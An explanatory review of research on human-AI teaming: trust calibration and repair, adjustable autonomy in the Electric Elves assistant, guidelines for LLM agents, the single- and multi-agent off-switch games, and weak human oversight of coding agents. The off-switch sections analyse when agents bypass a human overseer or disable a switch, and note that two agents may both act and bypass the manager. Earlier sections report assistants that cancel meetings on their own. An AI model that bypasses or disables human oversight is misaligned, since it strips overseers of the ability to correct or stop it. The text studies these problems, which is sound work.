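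Even an informative confidence level helps only if the person has a better option when confidence is low. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* describes a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which displaying an AI's confidence improved trust calibration but not performance. In the robot task, people could put on protective gear if they doubted the robot, but someone who doubts an AI's answer to a hard question may have no better answer of their own.

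### Trust without better performance

Explanations can also raise trust without improving the team's results. In *Trusting Artificial Agents* (AAMAS 2023), Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian asked 60 people to play the cooking game Overcooked with a computer-controlled partner. Half could see the partner's intentions at three levels: its overall goal, its next step and its immediate movement. The other half could not. Everyone played 50 rounds of 50 seconds and then filled in a questionnaire.

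Players who saw the intentions trusted the agent more (*p* = 0.028) and thought it contributed more to the team (*p* = 0.019). Le Guillou and colleagues use perceived contribution as an indirect measure of acceptability, reasoning that people who accept an agent are willing to leave more of the work to it. There was weak evidence that cooperation felt smoother (*p* = 0.056). Average scores were slightly lower with explanations, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.370).

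Players who saw the intentions also pressed fewer keys (*p* = 0.046) but performed about as many useful actions, such as picking up an onion or serving a dish, so they may have wasted less effort. Teams scored higher when the person did more of the work, which suggests that the agent was not a very good partner. The explanations made the agent's contribution look larger, but its measured contribution changed less.

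This makes overtrust possible, but the experiment cannot establish it because both groups had an equally capable partner. A test of calibration would also need a better or worse agent, to see whether trust changed with the agent's ability. Fernandes and Sardinha also found no clear improvement in scores using the same game. The 2023 result would count as a success if explanations were judged by trust ratings alone.

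### Repairing trust after an error

Trust usually falls when an agent makes a mistake, and some researchers study how the agent can win it back. In a JAAMAS study that also appeared at AAMAS 2022, Kox and colleagues had 66 people, mostly students, cross hostile territory in a shooter-style game. A robot, secretly controlled by an experimenter in the next room, advised them three times. Its first advice was correct, but it then reported no enemies just before one attacked. Afterwards it admitted that the advice had been wrong. Depending on the group, it also explained why (the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon), expressed regret ("I am really sorry"), did both or did neither.

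Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the mistake, then rose to 4.44 after the message and a third piece of advice. Kox and colleagues conclude that expressing regret was crucial to this recovery. The recovery was significant in the group that received both regret and an explanation (*p* < 0.001), just short of significance with regret alone (*p* = 0.056), and not significant with an explanation alone or with neither.

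The group that received both had lost more trust than the others before hearing any apology. Some of its larger recovery may have been a return to a more typical level, and it still ended with less trust than the group that received neither. The study is therefore modest evidence that an apology changes how people feel about an agent. It gives no evidence that an apology changes what they do, since the type of apology had no significant effect on people's willingness to follow the robot's next piece of advice.

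*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 22 experiments with 3,763 people by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan. Apologies and explanations repaired trust best, but Esterwood called the overall effect too small to be practically meaningful. In an earlier study by the same researchers, trust did not fully recover after three mistakes and three attempts at repair (World Economic Forum, 2023).

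Whether trust should be repaired depends on what the mistake reveals about the agent. A firefighter who has seen the robot judge 95 out of 100 rooms correctly should trust it only slightly less after one more error, which lowers its success rate from 95% to about 94%. If they stop using the robot, restoring their trust improves calibration. The participants in the shooter game had seen one correct and one incorrect piece of advice, so a sharp loss of trust was reasonable. If the robot's fault remains, an apology that restores trust encourages over-reliance.

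An explanation can help people predict the next error. Someone who knows that the robot misclassifies enemies with allied weapons can watch for that mistake, but an apology alone doesn't help them judge when to be careful. A promise to improve is only useful if the agent keeps it. In the 2018 reconnaissance study, the robot promised to update its algorithms after the mission but made the same kind of error throughout, and the promise had no significant overall effect on trust or decisions. Esterwood recommends that a robot master a task before trying to regain someone's trust.

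*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) compared how explanations repair trust after an error and after a deliberate risk. A partner led participants into a hazard, then said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly chosen the fastest route. Explaining the error repaired trust in the partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, while explaining the choice repaired only trust in its ability. This was true whether the partner was a person or a robot. The difference seems sensible, because better sensors would not help if the partner was willing to put people at risk to save time.

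### How far an agent trusts a person

Agents also have to decide when to depend on people. Artificial trust is an agent's estimate of how far it can rely on a human teammate for a particular task, and it can be as badly calibrated as a person's trust in an agent. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) provides a public benchmark of how well language models rely on imperfect partners.

At the 2025 ACM International Conference on Intelligent Virtual Agents, a group at Delft presented a study of how an agent should tell people about its trust in them. Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, had 120 people take part in a simulated search and rescue mission with a robot. The robot's trust in a person for each task is the sum of two estimates, which both start at 0:

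trust = competence (can they do it?) + willingness (will they do it?)

The robot raises or lowers these estimates by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 after each relevant action, depending on the action's importance, and keeps total trust between −1 and 1. It also assumes that people prefer easier tasks and adjusts willingness accordingly. A separate confidence value rises when several observations agree. The robot acts on its trust only if this value is high enough, to avoid drawing conclusions too early.

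If a person reports a critically injured victim who is not there, the robot subtracts 0.4 from both estimates. Ignoring the adjustment for preferences, one such report would lower trust from 0 to −0.8. The robot's message calls the report a lie, although the person might have made an honest mistake.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues compared ordinary messages about the mission with five ways of communicating trust:

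- short written explanations whenever trust changed
- a live bar chart with colours and emoticons, but no explanation
- live charts with explanations
- occasional written summaries with explanations
- occasional charts with explanations.

All four versions with explanations increased people's trust in the robot, from an average of 3.66 out of 5 to between 4.09 and 4.24. Satisfaction rose from 3.79 to between 4.28 and 4.51. The bar chart alone produced no significant increase in either. But the five versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the study does not show that explanations work better than the chart.

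The chart may still have affected behaviour. The robot's estimate of people's competence averaged 0.80 with the chart and 0.66 with ordinary messages, and was also higher in two of the groups with explanations. People may have become better teammates, or they may have learned which actions the robot rewards, such as announcing where they were going to search. The share of the robot's suggestions that people accepted did not change significantly.

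Different students built the different versions, so it is hard to separate the effects of timing, format and explanation. Most participants were aged 18 to 24 and had a background in computer science. The robot's trust in them was consistently high, so the study provides little evidence about how people react when an agent distrusts them. Centeio Jorge and colleagues give the example of an agent that calls for help because it correctly judges its human co-pilot unable to fly in fog, while the co-pilot firmly believes the opposite.

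## Sharing control and deferring to people

An agent may have a good estimate of how far it can rely on someone, but it still has to choose when to hand them a decision. Adjustable autonomy is an agent's ability to vary, while running, how much it decides itself and how much it passes to a person. A drawback of asking is that people take time to answer, which may keep others waiting.

### Asking, waiting and taking back control

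An early test began in 2000, when a research group at the University of Southern California started using Electric Elves, an office system that gave each member a software assistant called Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings, found speakers for research talks and ordered lunch. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe how the first version failed.

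That version learned from each user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. This helped, but in daily use the assistants still made some dramatic mistakes:

- One cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
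- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

The developers' solution was to have Friday plan a whole sequence of steps in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. Friday can ask the user, wait for a set time, buy more time by postponing the meeting, or decide. If an answer arrives at time *t*, its value is the expected quality of the decision, *EQ*(*t*), minus the cost of having kept the team waiting, *W*(*t*). Friday weights these values by the probability *P*(*t*) that the answer arrives at that time:

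expected value = ∫ *P*(*t*) × [*EQ*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*

In an invented example, a meeting is due to start and the user is missing. The user's answer would be worth 10 points and Friday's own guess 3. In each five-minute period, there is a 50% chance that the user replies (for simplicity, at the end of the period). Keeping colleagues in the room subtracts 1 point after five minutes, 4 after ten and 16 after fifteen. Postponing the meeting by fifteen minutes subtracts 2 points, but nobody waits in the room during that time.

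| Strategy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 3 | 3.00 |
| Ask, then decide after 5 minutes | 0.5 × (10 − 1) + 0.5 × (3 − 1) | 5.50 |
| Ask, then decide after 10 minutes | 0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × (10 − 4) + 0.25 × (3 − 4) | 5.75 |
| Ask, then decide after 15 minutes | 0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.125 × (10 − 16) + 0.125 × (3 − 16) | 3.63 |
| Ask for 5 minutes, postpone, ask for 15 more, then decide | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (0.875 × 10 + 0.125 × 3 − 1 − 2) | 7.56 |

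Postponing is best here. If postponing carried a penalty of 8 points, perhaps because the meeting filled a lecture hall, the last strategy would be worth only 4.56, and Friday should ask the user, wait ten minutes and then decide. The fixed five-minute limit failed because no single strategy is best in every situation. Friday should take back control once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the user's answer over its own.

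The new version of Friday found its strategies with a Markov decision process that had 2,800 states for each meeting. It could not postpone a meeting more than three times. Users could add their own rules, such as a ban on moving meetings to lunchtime.

Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that the system never repeated the earlier mistakes. This evidence comes from their own research group and has no comparison group. The users also adapted, and some came to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late.

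The model also assumes that the user's answer is correct. That is reasonable when Friday asks users whether they will be at a meeting, because they know their own plans better than it does. It is less reasonable when an agent asks someone to approve a step they don't fully understand.

### Guidelines for agents built on language models

Such questions often arise with agents based on language models. The 24 guidelines by Yurrita and colleagues are for teams that include these agents. They address the agent, the person working with it, the team's designer and the organisation around them.

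The work began with a workshop where 15 experts discussed what OpenAI's Operator, an agent that performs tasks on the web, would need to be a good teammate. Yurrita and colleagues then extracted 481 design recommendations from 93 papers and condensed these and the workshop's results into 27 guidelines. Ten other experts, five in a survey and five in interviews, applied the guidelines to scenarios in which an agent had made a mistake. The researchers discarded one survey response because its quality dropped towards the end. They then merged overlapping guidelines, which left 24.

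The workshop experts wanted the person to keep overall control. They accepted that control would shift during a task, and asked for a proper handover each time. An agent should check with the user when it is unsure, for example whether a product is gluten-free. The experts also suggested that agents ask for consent, avoid unsafe websites and never make payments or modify files on their own.

The rule about files would be too strict for a coding assistant, one of the four kinds of agent in the evaluation, because its job is to change files. Someone has to choose which changes need permission. The guidelines give no way to calculate this, whereas Friday's model did, at least for meetings.

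One guideline for agents was originally to "provide explanations" so that people could check their output. Experts feared that step-by-step explanations would lead to over-reliance, so Yurrita and colleagues changed "explanations" to "information". Under the revised guideline, agents should provide data sources, signs of uncertainty and ways to give feedback. The change fits the experiments in which explanations raised trust without improving results.

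The guidelines suited the coding and legal assistants better than the travel and health assistants. One expert asked about the travel assistant, "Who is the team here?" The guidelines assume that people and agents work together repeatedly and learn from each other, but experts saw the consumer cases as one-off interactions. All 25 experts worked at academic institutions, and no working team has tested the guidelines. Specialists mostly found them clear and relevant, but the study does not show whether they prevent accidents.

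### The off-switch game

Guidelines like these assume that an agent will accept a person's decision. An agent that pursues a fixed goal may have a reason not to, since it can't achieve the goal once switched off. Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent's own interest in serving a person would make it corrigible.

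In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The robot wants to do what is best for the person but is unsure what *U* is. It has three options:

- **Act:** bypass the person and carry out the action, for a payoff of *U*.
- **Wait:** announce the action and let the person either approve it or switch the robot off.
- **Switch itself off:** receive a payoff of 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the person knows the true value and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The extra 3 points come from the harm the person would prevent. With a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad,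 but a robot that is certain gains nothing from waiting.

Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. They represent human error with a number β. The person approves an action worth *U* with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*U*/β)), so serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. When β is 1, the person wrongly approves an action worth −1 about 27% of the time and an action worth −3 about 5% of the time. As β grows, the probability of approval approaches 50%, whatever the action is worth.

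The robot should then wait only if its own uncertainty is large enough compared with the person's error. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, an AAMAS paper, found the exact threshold for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It waits if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

For positive μ, the proof writes the gain from waiting as the average of a function over a normal distribution centred on μ − σ²/2β. By symmetry, the function's positive and negative parts cancel exactly when this centre is 0, so the threshold for acting is μ = σ²/2β. With σ² = 1 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so a robot that expects the action to be worth 0.48 waits and one that expects 0.6 acts. If β rises to 2, the threshold falls to 0.25 and both robots act.

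A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants becomes less useful, even though the formula might suggest making robots as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The exact threshold also depends on convenient assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and calls the original version's assumptions "typically not realistic". The need for uncertainty depends less on the details. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the person send the robot a message about their preferences. They too found that, if the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

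Two other simplifications favour waiting. First, the robot can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Second, the game has no penalty for waiting, whereas delay was the main drawback of waiting for Friday. The robot that expects 0.48 gains only about 0.01 by waiting, so even a small penalty for delay could make it act without waiting.

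### Two agents and one off switch

Agrawal and colleagues asked whether agents that would each wait when alone also wait when there are several. In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, so their joint value is 0.4*U*₁ + 0.6*U*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, both with a variance of 1. The manager knows the true values but makes errors with β = 1.

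The table shows what each agent expects to get, with agent 1's payoff first:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48). But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does better by acting (0.41 against 0.39), and agent 2's best response is then to act too (0.10 against 0.03). The only pure Nash equilibrium, where each agent makes a definite choice and neither gains by changing only its own, is for both to act and bypass the manager. By their own estimates, both would have been better off if both had waited.

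An agent may launch its own campaign rather than wait because, if it waits, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Launching its own campaign takes part of the budget away from the other one.

The paper's rule for whether an agent will wait when the other acts confirms the result. It applies the single-agent threshold to what the agent's action would add. Agent 1's action would add (0.4*U*₁ + 0.6*U*₂) − *U*₂ = 0.4*U*₁ − 0.4*U*₂. This has a mean of 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384 and a variance of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, which gives a threshold of 0.16. The mean is above the threshold, so agent 1 acts. Agent 2 also acts, because its mean is 0.576 and its threshold is 0.36.

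The problem can arise even when the agents are not so close to the single-agent threshold of 0.5. If each agent expects *m* from its own campaign and −*m* from the other's, the same rule makes it an equilibrium for both to act whenever *m* is above 0.3, although both waiting can also be an equilibrium.

Deference carries over when the agents' values simply add up, as they might if the campaigns had separate budgets and customers. Agent 1 then adds (*U*₁ + *U*₂) − *U*₂ = *U*₁, whatever the other agent does. If each agent strictly prefers waiting when alone, the only pure equilibrium is for both to wait, and the argument extends to any number of agents. But a small departure from additivity can break this. Suppose an agent expects 0.4 from its own action, and acting together brings a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent acts, its expected contribution rises to 0.55, above the threshold of 0.5,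 so it no longer waits.

The advertising example also depends on the agents' beliefs staying fixed. Each knows that the other holds the opposite view of both campaigns, yet neither changes its mind. If they gave both views equal weight, they would expect each campaign to be worth 0 and would both wait. They also move at the same time and cannot communicate. The outcome might be different if one could commit to waiting first, or if they could agree to wait, though Agrawal and colleagues warn that agents could also misrepresent their intentions. Finally, the example has a single overseer who knows the true payoffs. Real managers often know less, and having several with different interests could make the problem harder.

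### What a person's approval is worth

In all these models, waiting is useful only if the person's decision carries information about the action's merit. If a person approves a fixed share *p* of actions regardless of merit, waiting is worth *p* × μ, which is never more than the better of acting (μ) and switching off (0). The robot therefore has no reason to wait for a person who approves out of habit, and waiting would prevent little harm.

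This seems to happen in practice. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

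The testers might have been more careful with their own files, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. Still, a safeguard that stops one dangerous command in twenty provides little protection. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because a plan is easier than a single command to compare with what they want, or because the plans were wrong more often.

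People may also be less involved where mistakes are harder to spot. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls* reports human oversight of about 67% for complex coding tasks, such as writing a compiler, and 87% for simple ones. The agent partly compensates by asking about twice as many questions on complex tasks.

Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, that people can intervene effectively only if they understand what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Agents that are usually right can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

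Seeing how agents reached even a short answer can take more reading than most people would do. In one study that Passi and Singh describe, a system of five agents had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

Checking only an agent's answer can miss serious errors. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its routine work. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The lead researcher found the mistake only by examining the agent's steps, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".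 This one case doesn't show how often such errors escape notice.

If organisations assign someone to oversee an agent without the time, knowledge or authority to do it, that person may take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. Passi and Singh therefore want developers and organisations to share responsibility. They argue that developers should make agents' work easier to inspect, and that organisations should specify who can stop an agent, demand its records or reject its output.

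They also recommend showing people a few useful signs of trouble instead of everything the agent does. In the same laboratory, a researcher checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should move in opposite directions, so some errors are visible at a glance. But the plot would still look plausible if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, which can happen when data pass between a programming language that counts from 0 and one that counts from 1.
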